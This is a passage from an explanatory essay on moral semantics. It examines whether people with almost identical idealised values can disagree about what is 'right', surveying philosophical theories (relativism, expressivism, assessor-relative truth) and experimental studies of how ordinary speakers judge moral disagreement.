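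Finlay, in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, no longer relies on the earlier explanation alone. He notes that if one diner says "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner," the other can't reply "That's false," even if the same sentence would be false coming from him. Finlay adds that most people don't realise that moral words are speaker-relative, so when they hear a real conflict of attitudes, they assume they are arguing about a single claim, a mistake nobody makes with "I".

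Idealised agents wouldn't frame their disagreement as being about what is "right". Finlay suggests that people are less willing to call a moral claim false the more aware they are that its content depends on the speaker. If so, idealised agents would be the most reluctant, because they would be fully aware of this. Ines could still object when Tomas picks the richer town by saying "No, not that one", as she might to a friend choosing a restaurant.

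Finlay thinks that relativists have paid too little attention to agreement, which their theory seems to make as hard to explain as disagreement. If two people with rival standards both favour an act, it's natural to say they agree that it ought to happen, even though their claims have different contents. Finlay can say this because they share an attitude to the act. So on his view, Ines and Tomas agree about the flooded site.

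That seems right, but it doesn't explain why they still seem to disagree about equality. Finlay can point to other choices, including the original one, where their preferences would conflict. But if two people would favour the same option in every possible choice, for different reasons, an account based on conflicting preferences about what to do would leave them nothing to disagree about.

Björnsson and Finlay's description of subscribing to a standard helps with the case of Vera and Otto. Vera doesn't want people in general to pursue their own welfare, least of all Otto. So her wish for the house doesn't come from a standard she wants people to conform to, and it need not count as a moral attitude. But some unusual cases also meet this condition. If Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser wants everyone to make paperclips and his pencil maximiser wants everyone to make pencils, the two machines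 disagree in the same way as Dora and Frank.

### Arguing about which concept to use

Two people can see exactly how much hair a man has and still argue about whether he is bald, because they disagree about how to use the word. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell think that many moral disagreements are of this kind, which philosophers call metalinguistic because they concern language. On this account, Ines and Tomas agree about the facts of both towns but disagree about which property people should use the word "right" for. The answer has practical consequences, because if Ines persuaded Tomas to adopt her concept and the standard behind it, he would choose the equal town too.

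Finlay accepts that people often argue about words in this way, but he denies that moral disagreement consists in this. When Ines and Tomas disagree about whether to choose the equal town, they seem to disagree about the town. Suppose Immanuel tells Gottfried that one ought to tell the truth even to an axe-wielding maniac, while Jeremy tells John, in a separate conversation, that one ought not to. Immanuel and Jeremy disagree about whether to tell the maniac the truth, even if neither has any view about how the other should use words.

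Suikkanen makes a similar point about eavesdroppers. Isabel overhears a stranger say that eating meat isn't wrong, and she tells her friend James that the stranger is mistaken. She isn't trying to change how either of them uses "wrong", since the stranger doesn't know she is there and James already shares her moral code.

People can also have views about language that don't match their moral views. Someone might want a political opponent to keep using a repugnant moral standard in public because it puts voters off, while their ally wants the opponent to stop. The two allies disagree about how the opponent should speak, but not about the opponent's policies. Some defenders of the metalinguistic account avoid these problems by limiting it to people who are actively arguing. As Finlay notes, Plunkett and Sundell don't limit theirs in this way.

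Idealised agents may also be unable to disagree about which concept people should use. Ines thinks that people should use her concept, and Tomas thinks that they should use his. But if "right" is speaker-relative, "should" presumably is too, so both claims can be true and the original problem recurs. Finlay mentions this regress in a footnote. A defender could reply that Ines and Tomas have conflicting preferences about which concept people use, but then it's hard to see why we couldn't have said the same about the towns in the first place.

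Ines and Tomas could also end the dispute about the word by saying "right-I" for what her standard favours and "right-T" for what his favours. Both could still say everything they can say now, and they would still want different towns. The ordinary word might be worth fighting over because it influences other people, but Vera and Otto could fight over it for that reason too. Vera would like the family to say that it's right for her to have the house, and Otto would like them to say the opposite.

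On the metalinguistic account, Ines and Tomas still have something to disagree about at the flooded site, because they favour different standards. Finlay sees this as part of the problem. If disagreement about an act is really disagreement about standards, then Ines and Tomas disagree about whether to build the equal town even though both favour building it. Their disagreement would also be the same whatever act they were discussing, because their standards would not change.

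### A cloud of propositions

Suikkanen tries to keep both speaker-relative meaning and ordinary contradiction. He starts from Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies's account of "might". Ed says "My keys might be in the car," and Greg replies "No, you still had them when we came in." If Ed was talking only about what he knew, Greg had no grounds for contradicting him, but if he meant what the two of them knew between them, he had no right to make the claim without asking Greg first.

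Von Fintel and Gillies suggest that the context doesn't settle which of these Ed meant. His remark puts a "cloud" of propositions into play, one for each group whose knowledge might be relevant. He is justified in making the remark as long as he would be justified in asserting at least one of them. Greg can then reject a different one, whichever would be most useful for finding the keys.

Suikkanen applies this to Ann, who says that eating meat isn't wrong, and Ben, who says that it is. Ann belongs to many overlapping moral communities, such as her country, her profession and her circle of friends, and is also a community of one. These communities have different moral codes, and nothing in the conversation shows which code she has in mind. So her remark puts into play a separate proposition for each code she could plausibly mean.

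Suikkanen thinks that a main purpose of moral conversation is to coordinate what people do, so Ben should reject a proposition whose denial will influence Ann. It would be useless to tell her that most people born at 4.24 a.m. have a code that condemns eating meat. He should appeal to a close-knit community whose concerns she shares and which is part of her sense of who she is. If he says that eating meat is wrong by that community's code, he denies one of the propositions that Ann put into play, and they disagree in the ordinary way.

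Suikkanen wants the account to cover people who know all the same empirical facts. But whether most members of a community accept a code is an empirical matter, and whether the code condemns eating meat is usually a matter of fact or logic. If Ann knows that her own community's code condemns it, she will reject the same proposition that Ben rejects.

Ines and Tomas could therefore agree about every proposition in the cloud. They both know that choosing the equal town is right by her standard and not by his. For people who share no concerns, Suikkanen suggests an appeal to the code that most of humankind accepts, but Ines and Tomas also both know what that code implies about the towns. They may still emphasise different propositions in the hope of influencing other people, but that is again a conflict of preferences.

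Dreier mentions a simpler way to give two speakers a common subject. Two people standing in different places can disagree about whether something is "here", because the conversation may determine an area that includes them both. Similarly, "right" might refer to whatever Ines's and Tomas's standards have in common. That would let them agree that cruelty is wrong, but it wouldn't help with the choice between the towns, because their standards differ on it.

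### Disagreement in plan

On the remaining proposals, "right" does not stand for a different property for each speaker. Allan Gibbard is an expressivist, meaning he explains moral and other normative words by the states of mind people use them to express, rather than by what they describe. In his theory, these states of mind are plans. When Cleo says that Anthony ought to give battle, she expresses her plan to give battle if she is in Anthony's situation. If Brutus says that Anthony ought not to, he expresses a plan not to give battle in that situation.

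As Dreier explains, a situation in this sense includes any feature of the person that might be relevant, such as being an only child or being in an angry mood. This gives the right result for Vera and Otto, who agree in plan even while they fight over the house, because each plans to claim it both if in Vera's position and if in Otto's. It also gives the right result for the two people with headaches, who disagree in plan because one plans to take the last dose and the other plans to leave it.

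Ines and Tomas can both plan for the situation of someone who has Tomas's values and has to choose between the two towns. Tomas plans to choose the richer town. Ines has already said that the equal town would be right even if she had Tomas's values, so she plans to choose that one. Their plans conflict because nobody could carry out both.

But Ines may not be entitled to plan in this way. Finlay considers the kidnapper in the revolver case, who never wanted Angie to survive but later says that she ought to have used the other gun. We can treat this remark as a plan for being in Angie's situation only if being in her situation includes wanting what she wanted. If the same holds for Tomas's situation, then Ines should plan to choose the richer town in it, and she and Tomas no longer disagree. A defender of Gibbard could reply that Ines decides which features of the situation matter. She may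 think that Angie's wish to live matters to what Angie should do, but that Tomas's lower regard for equality doesn't matter to which town anyone should choose.

Finlay's main objection is that Gibbard's theory has trouble explaining disagreement between people who have different information. Angie plans to use the left-hand gun if she knows only what she knows now, and Bertie plans to use the right-hand gun if he knows about the five earlier shots. A sensible person could have both plans, so on this theory Angie and Bertie don't seem to disagree. The objection doesn't apply to idealised agents, because they have the same information.

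At the flooded site, Ines and Tomas have the same plan, but they still have different plans for the original choice. Gibbard's theory can represent this difference using what he calls hyperplans, each of which specifies an action for every possible circumstance. Nobody's plans are that complete, so the theory represents a person's plans by the set of hyperplans they haven't ruled out. Contradictory moral claims correspond to sets with no hyperplan in common, so anyone who accepted both would have ruled out every hyperplan.

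### Truth relative to the person assessing

The philosopher John MacFarlane developed a different way of changing the semantics. His examples include judgments about what is delicious or funny, and Dreier notes that he was not defending the view for morality. Max Kölbel does defend such a view for morality. On his account, two people who use the same moral sentence express the same proposition, but that proposition can be true relative to one moral perspective and false relative to another.

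Truth that varies in this way is less strange than it may sound. It's plausible that the sentence "The United States has never had a black president" expresses a proposition that was true in the early 1800s and is false now. MacFarlane suggests that standards of taste could play the same role as times, so that the proposition that apples are delicious could be true by one person's standard and false by another's.

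If "right" works this way, Ines accepts and Tomas rejects the same proposition, that choosing the equal town is right. Each judges the other's view by their own standard and concludes that the other has made a mistake. This seems to give them the disagreement that speaker relativism couldn't provide.

The flooded site also looks like a more promising case of disagreement on this view. Both agents accept that the equal town is the right choice there, but "equality matters for its own sake" can express a further proposition, which one person might accept and another reject. So people who make the same choices could still disagree about their reasons. All of this depends on whether accepting a proposition that someone else rejects amounts to disagreeing with them.

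### Why neither theory gets disagreement for free

Dreier argues that it doesn't, at least when truth is relative, and that Gibbard's theory has a corresponding problem. He first shows that speaker relativism, Gibbard's expressivism and relative truth use almost the same formal machinery. In speaker relativism, the meaning of "choosing the equal town is right" is a function that takes a moral standard and returns an ordinary proposition about the town.

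Gibbard's version uses a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a hyperplan, but we can turn this set into a function that maps each hyperplan to the set of worlds paired with it. A set of worlds is a common way to represent a proposition, so this is a function from hyperplans to propositions. The relativist about truth pairs worlds with moral standards, and we can turn those pairs into a function from standards to propositions in the same way.

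The three theories therefore assign nearly the same mathematical object to the sentence, but a speaker relativist calls it the sentence's character, while the other two theories call it the content that people accept or reject. If only those two theories allow for disagreement, something other than the formalism must explain why.

One person can accept a content that another rejects without the two disagreeing. The philosopher Andy Egan has proposed that someone in Canberra who thinks that Sydney is nearby accepts a content that someone in Boston rejects. But nobody would say that these two disagree, since both know that only one of them is near Sydney. The philosopher Ragnar Francén makes the same objection to Kölbel. Kant and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart could agree that punishing an innocent person is wrong from Kant's perspective and not wrong from Smart's. Ines and Tomas likewise agree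 about how the equal town fares by each of their standards.

MacFarlane accepts that disagreement takes more than one person accepting what another rejects. If you say at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and someone else says at three that he isn't, you haven't disagreed. MacFarlane therefore adds that the acceptance and the rejection must not both be accurate when assessed from a single context. But Dreier points out that we could define accuracy this way for "nearby" too. The judgment that Sydney is nearby would then be inaccurate as assessed from Boston, but there would still be no disagreement.

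The difference must then lie in how people use the words. MacFarlane suggests that we are entitled to challenge claims that are inaccurate by our own standards, and that the speaker then has to defend them. Dreier imagines people who follow this rule with a new sentence, "It is throbby in here," which they may assert when they have a headache. When one person says it, another who feels fine challenges it, and the first clutches his head to show that it was accurate. They could talk this way, but one of them simply has a headache and the other doesn't. Rules for challenging claims don't by themselves create a disagreement.

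Dreier finds the corresponding gap in Gibbard's theory by looking at negation. Suppose that Judith thinks you ought to write an invitation by hand. There are three ways to put "not" into that sentence:

- It is not the case that Judith thinks you ought to write it by hand. She may never have thought about invitations.
- Judith thinks it is not the case that you ought to write it by hand. She may think that printing it would be just as good.
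- Judith thinks you ought not to write it by hand.

A plan not to write by hand fits the last sentence, and having no plan at all fits the first. Neither fits the view that both options are permissible. Someone who hasn't ruled out either option is undecided, so she doesn't change her mind when she settles on writing by hand. But someone who thought both were permissible does change her mind if she comes to think that writing by hand is required.

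A defender of Gibbard could say that to think writing by hand isn't required is to disagree with anyone who plans on the basis that it is. But this explains the meaning of "not" by using the idea of disagreeing with a plan, so it assumes that we already understand disagreement, which Gibbard's theory was supposed to explain.

### Attitudes that one person couldn't combine

One reply is that we also need to explain why contradictory beliefs conflict when other psychological differences between people don't. Paul Horwich suggests that they conflict because beliefs guide action. If two people want the same result but disagree about what will produce it, one will favour an action that the other opposes. Conflicting moral attitudes have the same effect more directly, so they should count as disagreements too. Dreier finds this promising, but his painkiller case is a counterexample, because the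 two people in it disagree without hindering each other.

MacFarlane replies that treating a difference as a controversy makes people uncomfortable, which encourages them to bring their attitudes into line with each other. This explains why we don't argue about "nearby", since talking can't bring two people's locations together. Dreier thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards, because I feel challenged by your attitude only if I already see it as disagreeing with mine. The reply also doesn't help much with idealised agents, because discomfort won't bring Ines and Tomas to the same view if each has finished reflecting.

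Dreier's own tentative suggestion is that two people's attitudes disagree when one person couldn't coherently hold both. Desires can conflict without being incoherent, as when someone wants to give a speech but is terrified of giving it. But suppose you prefer taking the last dumpling to leaving it, and also prefer being polite to being rude, and then realise that taking it would be rude. Your preferences are now incoherent, and one of them has to change. Similarly, Ines couldn't add Tomas's preference for the richer town to her own preferences without changing her mind, so on this view they disagree.

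This helps with Judith, who can be indifferent between writing and printing. Being indifferent between two brands of cola is different from being undecided between a soft drink and water. It also covers a kind of disagreement that involves no conflict of aims. Suppose a third idealised agent, Noor, values the two towns equally and so thinks either choice is permissible. She won't stand in Ines's way, and she will be satisfied whichever town they build. But Ines prefers one town, and nobody can both prefer one and be indifferent between the two, so Noor and Ines disagree.

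The case of Vera and Otto shows that the proposal needs to specify how preferences are described. If we use names, she prefers that Vera get the house and he prefers that Otto get it, and one person couldn't coherently hold both preferences. If we use "I", each prefers "that I get the house", and Vera could accept Otto's preference without changing her own. The second description gives the right result here but seems to fail elsewhere. Someone who prefers "that I have soup" doesn't disagree with someone who prefers "that I have salad", yet nobody could prefer both at once.

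Gibbard's plans for other people's situations can handle both cases. The person who likes soup can plan to have salad if she has the other person's tastes, because she thinks tastes matter to what someone should eat. Ines doesn't adjust her plan for the choice between towns to fit Tomas's values. So the best case for saying that Ines and Tomas disagree combines Dreier's requirement with Gibbard's plans. They disagree about which town to choose in a situation that both can consider, and neither could adopt the other's plan without giving up their own. On this account, they disagree even though their values are almost the same, so long as those values lead to different plans for that situation.

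This doesn't require Gibbard's semantics. Dreier points out that speaker relativists can use the same account of conflicting attitudes by treating the attitude as a condition for sincerely making the claim. Ines's sentence would still attribute a property determined by her own standard. So if Ines and Tomas disagree because of their plans, their disagreement doesn't depend on replacing the relativist account of what "right" means.

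Dreier admits that he can't fully explain why preferences have to be coherent. We could instead leave disagreement unexplained and treat it as a basic notion, since people usually recognise it, but he warns that this is risky for everyone who rejects moral realism. Perhaps people recognise moral disagreements only because they assume that moral sentences state facts that don't depend on anyone's outlook. The sense that Ines and Tomas disagree would then rest on an assumption that speaker relativists, expressivists and relativists about truth all deny.

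The table sets out what each account implies for Ines and Tomas, given that they know all the facts and know each other's values.

| Account | What they disagree about | Is either mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in attitude (Stevenson) | Which town to have, since they want different ones | No |
| Preferences voiced through "ought" (Björnsson and Finlay; Finlay) | Which town to choose; their claims are consistent but express conflicting preferences | No; both claims are true |
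| Dispute over concepts (Plunkett and Sundell) | Which property people should use "right" for | Not about the towns; on the choice of concept, only if some standard for concepts is shared |
| Cloud of propositions (Suikkanen) | Nothing, because they agree about every proposition in the cloud | No |
| Disagreement in plan (Gibbard) | What to do when facing the choice, including with the other's values | Each can call the other mistaken, which is a way of rejecting the other's plan |
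| Assessor-relative truth (Kölbel; MacFarlane for taste) | Whether choosing the equal town is right, if accepting what another person rejects is enough | Tomas is by Ines's standard, and Ines is by his |
| Preferences one person couldn't combine (Dreier) | Which town to prefer | No, unless we add a standard independent of both |

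## Do ordinary speakers hear a disagreement when moral standards differ?

Chappell thought it obvious that Bob and Sally disagree about abortion, and he counted this against any theory on which both could be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. E. Moore pressed a similar objection in 1912 against the view that moral claims report the speaker's own attitudes. The objection assumes that ordinary speakers hear a disagreement when people with different moral standards argue, and that when two people disagree, at least one must be wrong. Both assumptions are partly about how people use moral words, so psychologists and philosophers have tested them by asking ordinary speakers.

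In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018), Khoo and Knobe call two claims exclusionary if at least one of them must be false. "3,677 is a prime number" and "3,677 is not a prime number" are exclusionary, while Sheldon's and Ivan's remarks about the weather in Honolulu and Moscow are not, since both can be true. Khoo and Knobe use the term "exclusion inference" for the step from the premise that two people disagree to the conclusion that their claims are exclusionary.

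### Does someone have to be mistaken?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, facts, social conventions and taste. One ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The researchers then told them that an earlier participant sharply disagreed about five of the statements, including two ethical ones. The students could answer that the other person was "surely mistaken", that possibly neither was mistaken, or that they themselves might be mistaken, or they could choose "other".

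Goodwin and Darley combined the two sets of answers into a score from 1 to 3. A response scored 3, or "fully objective", if the student called the statement true or false rather than an opinion and thought that someone was mistaken. Ethical statements averaged 2.56, compared with 2.91 for facts, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. Half of the 100 responses about ethics were fully objective. In a second experiment, with 76 participants, they replaced the question about truth and opinion with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?" Of the 152 responses about ethics, 107 (70%) were fully objective.

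The important figure for speaker relativism is how often people thought that someone had to be mistaken. Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, complains that Goodwin and Darley did not report this figure separately, but we can work it out from the breakdown of the scores. Participants judged the other person "surely mistaken" in 66 of the 100 responses in the first experiment and 111 of the 152 in the second. In about a fifth of responses in each experiment, they judged that neither person needed to be mistaken.

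The students probably pictured someone much like themselves. A speaker relativist would agree that one party must be mistaken if both have the same standard, so these answers don't count against the view. Answers also varied with the issue. In the second experiment, 83% of participants thought there could be a correct answer about robbing the bank, but only 17% thought so about assisted death.

In an earlier study by Shaun Nichols, two characters from different cultures, John and Fred, argue about whether it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it. About 78% of participants said that one of them was right and the other wrong. But Nichols told participants almost nothing about either culture, so they may not have imagined standards very different from their own.

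### Judges from further away

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that people would answer differently if they thought seriously about unfamiliar ways of life. Similarly, an American might say that anyone who denies that January is a winter month is wrong, but reconsider when reminded that January is a summer month in Australia.

In one study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York considered two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is morally wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. For some students, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. For others, he was a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior culture in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or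 friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

The students rated the statement that "at least one of them must be wrong" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The pattern was similar but weaker among 151 students in Singapore, where the judge's identity explained about 4% of the variance in answers, compared with 16% in New York.

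People often stop answering similar cases differently if they can compare them directly and see the difference as a bias. So the researchers showed all three judges to another 61 students, and the average answers still fell from 5.2 to 4.3 to 3.7. In a further study of 118 students, the killer and the knife-stabber were either American or Algerian. Their nationality made no overall difference, but the judge's identity still did. We would expect this if people apply the standards of the person judging, as they would under speaker relativism, rather than those of the person who acted.

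### Disagreement without error

Khoo and Knobe asked about disagreement and error separately, whereas Sarkissian and colleagues did not ask whether the two judges disagreed. Khoo and Knobe recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In their story, Sam tells a classmate that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim overhears and interrupts, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In other versions, Jim interrupts two members of an Amazonian tribe or two extraterrestrials.

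Each participant read one version and rated one statement from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the statement was either that at least one of the judgments must be incorrect or that it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". Philosophers often test for disagreement by asking whether "No" is appropriate, but this test is indirect. In the second experiment, Khoo and Knobe therefore removed "No" from Jim's reply and had some participants rate the statement that the two speakers "disagree".

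| Experiment | Statement rated | Same culture | Other culture | Extraterrestrials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (248 people) | At least one judgment must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Saying "No" was appropriate | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 (521 people) | At least one judgment must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | The speakers disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The ratings for error fell as the speakers became less alike, but the ratings for disagreement stayed high. In the first experiment, the gap between the two ratings was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrials. In the larger second experiment, it was significant in all three versions.

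A third experiment, with 299 people, compared the stabbing with a factual dispute, in which a Pentar says that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter and Jim says that he never did. Participants thought that "No" was appropriate (5.6) and that someone must be incorrect (5.2), and these two averages did not differ significantly. For the stabbing, the averages were 5.1 and 3.7. So people aren't simply unwilling to treat extraterrestrials as wrong.

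These results undermine the exclusion inference. If people hear Jim and a Pentar disagreeing but allow that both could be correct, then hearing a disagreement doesn't prove that both use "wrong" for the same property. Chappell would need another reason to think that Bob's and Sally's terms have the same referent. The results don't prove that speakers refer to different properties either. Khoo and Knobe note that several accounts could explain them, including conflicting attitudes and disputes over how to use a word. They themselves suggest that the speakers make incompatible proposals about which norms to adopt, much as someone might answer "Let's get a coffee" with "No, let's get a beer."

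The results also bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser do not disagree about anything, because Pentars are much like those machines. Many participants seem to have accepted that neither Jim nor a Pentar had to be wrong, but still heard a disagreement.

The evidence is weaker than Khoo and Knobe's summary of it, though. They write that people are inclined to deny that one of the speakers must be incorrect. But even for extraterrestrials, the average in the second experiment was 4.2, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Answers varied widely, so the average probably reflects a split between people who thought that someone had to be wrong and people who didn't. No participant rated both statements, so although many would very likely have accepted the disagreement and denied the error, we have to infer this by comparing groups.

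Jim also speaks directly to the person he contradicts. Khoo and Knobe limit their claims to disagreement as an activity, something people do in conversation. Two people can disagree in this sense even if they secretly believe the same thing, as when one contradicts the other to be polite. So we can't tell from the experiments whether people would hear a disagreement between Ines and Tomas if the two had never met.

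### Is "wrong" an indexical in ordinary speech?

Beebe argues that researchers, including himself, misread many of the earlier results by taking the answer "one of them must be mistaken" as a sign of belief in objective moral truth. A cultural relativist would give the same answer about two people from one culture, and anyone would give it about two Americans who disagree over which side of the road to drive on. In his view, most of the questions in these studies measure whether people think two judgments can both be correct.

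Khoo and Knobe give a related example about indexicals. Suppose people in two different places make opposite claims about "the speed of light here". Anyone who knows that light travels at the same speed everywhere will say that one of them must be incorrect, even though "here" is an indexical.

Beebe then asks which theory of moral language best fits the pattern of answers. Besides the effect of cultural distance, he cites studies he and his colleagues ran in the United States, China, Poland and Ecuador. Participants were less likely to say that someone must be mistaken about an issue when they held weaker opinions on it or thought their society was divided over it.

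Beebe argues that participants should always say one party must be mistaken if "wrong" refers to the same property for everyone, and never say so if moral claims merely report the speaker's attitudes. He also argues that if truth is relative to the person assessing a claim, participants should apply their own standards to both speakers. Those standards clearly condemn stabbing passersby, so it shouldn't matter where the speakers come from. Beebe concludes that ordinary speakers treat moral words as indexicals whose content depends on the standards in force where they are used.

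Beebe's standards belong to a conversation or a culture, rather than to the individual as in speaker relativism. Khoo and Knobe note that Dreier's theory would need some modification to predict the results of Sarkissian and colleagues. Sam and his classmate come from the same culture, but if one approves of the stabbing and the other condemns it, their personal standards may well differ. A speaker relativist who appeals to idealised values could reply that participants expect two such students to agree after reflection, but the researchers didn't ask about that.

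Beebe's explanation also does not easily account for people's responses to Jim's conversation. He, like Khoo and Knobe, suggests that if the speakers share no standard, it may be indeterminate which norms apply, and then neither claim is true or false. That would explain why people deny that one of the speakers must be incorrect. But the contrasting option in the question was that "both of them could actually be correct", and a claim that is neither true nor false isn't correct.

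### Tolerance, doubt and misunderstanding

Someone who says that both judges could be correct may only mean that both have good reasons for what they believe. Sarkissian and colleagues tested this with 90 students at Duke University, who read about a classmate and a Mamilon with opposite beliefs. Some beliefs were moral, such as whether it was wrong for a man to rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and others were factual, such as whether pasta grows on trees. In the moral cases, students agreed less that one belief must be incorrect (2.9, compared with 4.7 in the factual cases) but agreed more that someone had no good reason for their belief (4.4, compared with 3.0). So they seem to have distinguished being correct from being justified.

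That result is also some evidence that participants were not just being tolerant. Students might think it rude to tell people from another culture that their morals are mistaken, but it is hardly more polite to say that they have no good reason for them. Khoo and Knobe's participants also thought Jim was entitled to say "No". Tolerance could still play some part, since Sarkissian and colleagues cite research in which people who gave relativist answers were more tolerant of those who disagreed with them.

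Uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation. The answer "Both of them could actually be correct" can mean that both claims might be true together or, more loosely, that the participant can't say which is true. Few participants can have been unsure about Dylan's stabbing, but many people are unsure about assisted death. If some participants were reporting doubt, we would expect Beebe's finding about weaker opinions.

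Participants may also have assumed that the alien didn't understand what Dylan had done to his victim. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, changed the design of the earlier studies, in part by addressing whether the alien could understand the harm, and found high rates of objectivism. This is the most direct challenge to the effect of cultural distance. If that effect arose because participants suspected the alien had missed something, Beebe would lose his main evidence against assessor-relative truth. Khoo and Knobe would also lose much of their evidence, since the gap between disagreement and error was widest for extraterrestrials. They would still have the smaller gap they found when both speakers came from the same culture.

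It is also unclear whether these answers reveal what "wrong" means or what people believe about morality. Khoo and Knobe need to assume only that their participants know English, not that the participants' moral views are true. They argue that if the meaning of "wrong" guaranteed that one speaker was incorrect, competent speakers should be able to see it. They admit that people's explicit theories about morality might override their grasp of the word. Goodwin and Darley's results suggest that such theories do influence people's answers, because participants who based their ethics on a divine being gave more objectivist ones.

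The choice of participants also matters. All six studies by Sarkissian and colleagues used students, and Beebe and Sackris, in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), found that younger people attributed less objectivity to moral statements than older people did. In their review, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe people as pluralists, who appear to treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative. If so, no single average can describe how ordinary speakers understand moral words.

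### Judges like Ines and Tomas

None of these experiments used fully informed judges whose values were nearly identical. The judges from the same culture presumably had similar values, but participants could easily suppose that Sam was ignorant, confused or callous. The Pentars had very different values, and participants may have doubted that they understood the stabbing.

People were most likely to say that someone must be wrong when the judges were alike, and Sousa and colleagues' findings suggest that they may be no less likely to say so when a judge is better informed. So ordinary speakers might well say that either Ines or Tomas is mistaken, which is not what speaker relativism implies. But they might change their minds once they accepted that neither had missed anything.

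To find out, researchers would have to vary how well informed the characters are separately from how similar their values are. Some participants would read about Ines and Tomas, and others about people who are equally well informed but have very different values, or who have similar values but ordinary gaps in their knowledge. A choice between towns would be a better example than a stabbing, because participants could see the appeal of either answer.

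Each participant should say whether Ines and Tomas disagree and, separately, whether at least one of them must be mistaken. The answer options should separate "both are correct", "neither is correct" and "I can't tell which is correct". Anyone who says one of them is mistaken should explain what the mistake is about. A participant who answers that Tomas must have overlooked how the poorest families would live hasn't accepted that he knows all the facts. But if participants agree that he has overlooked nothing and still say he is wrong about which town is right, they are not using "right" as speaker relativism says they do. Some participants should also read a version in which Ines and Tomas never meet, to show whether people hear a disagreement only when one person answers another.

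## How similar must two people's values be for them to mean the same thing by "right"?

The argument that Ines and Tomas can't disagree about what is right would apply equally to two people whose values differed by less than anyone could notice. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could change what a word refers to.

Suppose two idealised agents care only about the total amounts of two goods, A and B, such as years of healthy life and years of schooling, no matter who benefits. Agent 1 counts a unit of A as worth 1.000 units of B, and Agent 2 counts it as worth 1.001. A minister can gain 1,000 units of A by giving up some B. Agent 1 thinks the trade is right if the minister gives up less than 1,000 units of B, and Agent 2 thinks so if the minister gives up less than 1,001. They therefore give different verdicts only when the trade requires giving up between 1,000 and 1,001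 units of B.

At a price of 900, both agents say that accepting is right. At 1,000.50, Agent 2 still says that it's right, but Agent 1 says that it isn't. Whether they agree at 900 and contradict each other at 1,000.50 depends on how similar two people's values must be for "right" to refer to the same property for both.

### Exact identity

The strictest rule is that two people mean the same thing by "right" only if their idealised values are identical. Identical values must mean the same preferences rather than the same utility numbers, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Agents 1 and 2 have different preferences, since one would accept some possible offers that the other would refuse. By this rule, they mean different properties by "right".

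On a speaker-relative account, the two agents would never make the same claim about what was right, even if their verdicts always matched. Suppose the minister can give up B only in blocks of nine, so that the amount can be 999 or 1,008 but nothing in between. The agents would then never face an offer on which their verdicts differed. A speaker relativist could add, as Finlay does, that they share an attitude to each offer, but it would still be odd that they couldn't share a belief about whether accepting it was right.

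Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, criticise a similarly strict theory in the philosophy of mind, on which "belief" refers to a state defined by its role in the complete scientific psychology of human beings. Everything common sense tells us about beliefs and desires could be true of Martians even if some of the more detailed laws of their psychology differed from ours. The theory implies that our word "belief" wouldn't apply to these Martians, which seems wrong. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory puts too much detail into the meaning of the word.

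An account of meaning is called chauvinistic if it ties a word so closely to the way one person or group uses it that real disagreements with others disappear. An account that requires two people to have exactly the same values to mean the same thing by "right" is open to this charge, even when both are human and their values differ by only a thousandth of a unit.

### Near enough

A more relaxed rule is that two people mean the same thing by "right" if their values are close enough. Bob suggested something like this when he offered to treat a question as shared if his and Sally's meanings matched "up to the third decimal place". If a difference of 0.001 is small enough, then Agents 1 and 2 mean the same thing, and at a price of 1,000.50 one of them denies what the other asserts.

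But there could also be an Agent 3, who counts a unit of A as worth 1.002 units of B. Agent 3's values are close enough to Agent 2's for them to mean the same thing by "right", and the same is true of Agent 4, at 1.003, and Agent 3. Continuing in steps of 0.001, we reach Agent 1,001, who counts a unit of A as worth 2.000 units of B. Each agent in the series means the same thing as the next. Sameness of reference is transitive, so if "right" refers to the same property for Agents 1 and 2, and for Agents 2 and 3, it refers to the same property for all three. Agents 1 and 1,001 must therefore mean the same thing too. Yet their values are far too different to satisfy the rule, and they disagree about whether to give up B for 1,000 units of A whenever the amount of B is between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Reducing the difference the rule allows would not solve the problem, because a longer series of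 smaller steps would still connect the two agents.

Rounding would make sameness of meaning transitive, but nothing about the agents would explain why the boundaries fall where they do. If "right" refers to one property for everyone whose value rounds to 1.00, and to another for everyone whose value rounds to 1.01, then people at 1.0049 and 1.0051 mean different things by it. People at 1.0051 and 1.0149 would mean the same thing, although they are much further apart.

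Or we could accept that everyone in the series means the same thing by "right". If this requires the people in between to exist, the death of Agent 500 could change what Agents 1 and 1,001 mean. If it is enough that such people could exist, almost any two agents will mean the same thing, however different their values, as long as a series of small changes leads from one to the other. A speaker's own values would then have very little to do with what they mean.

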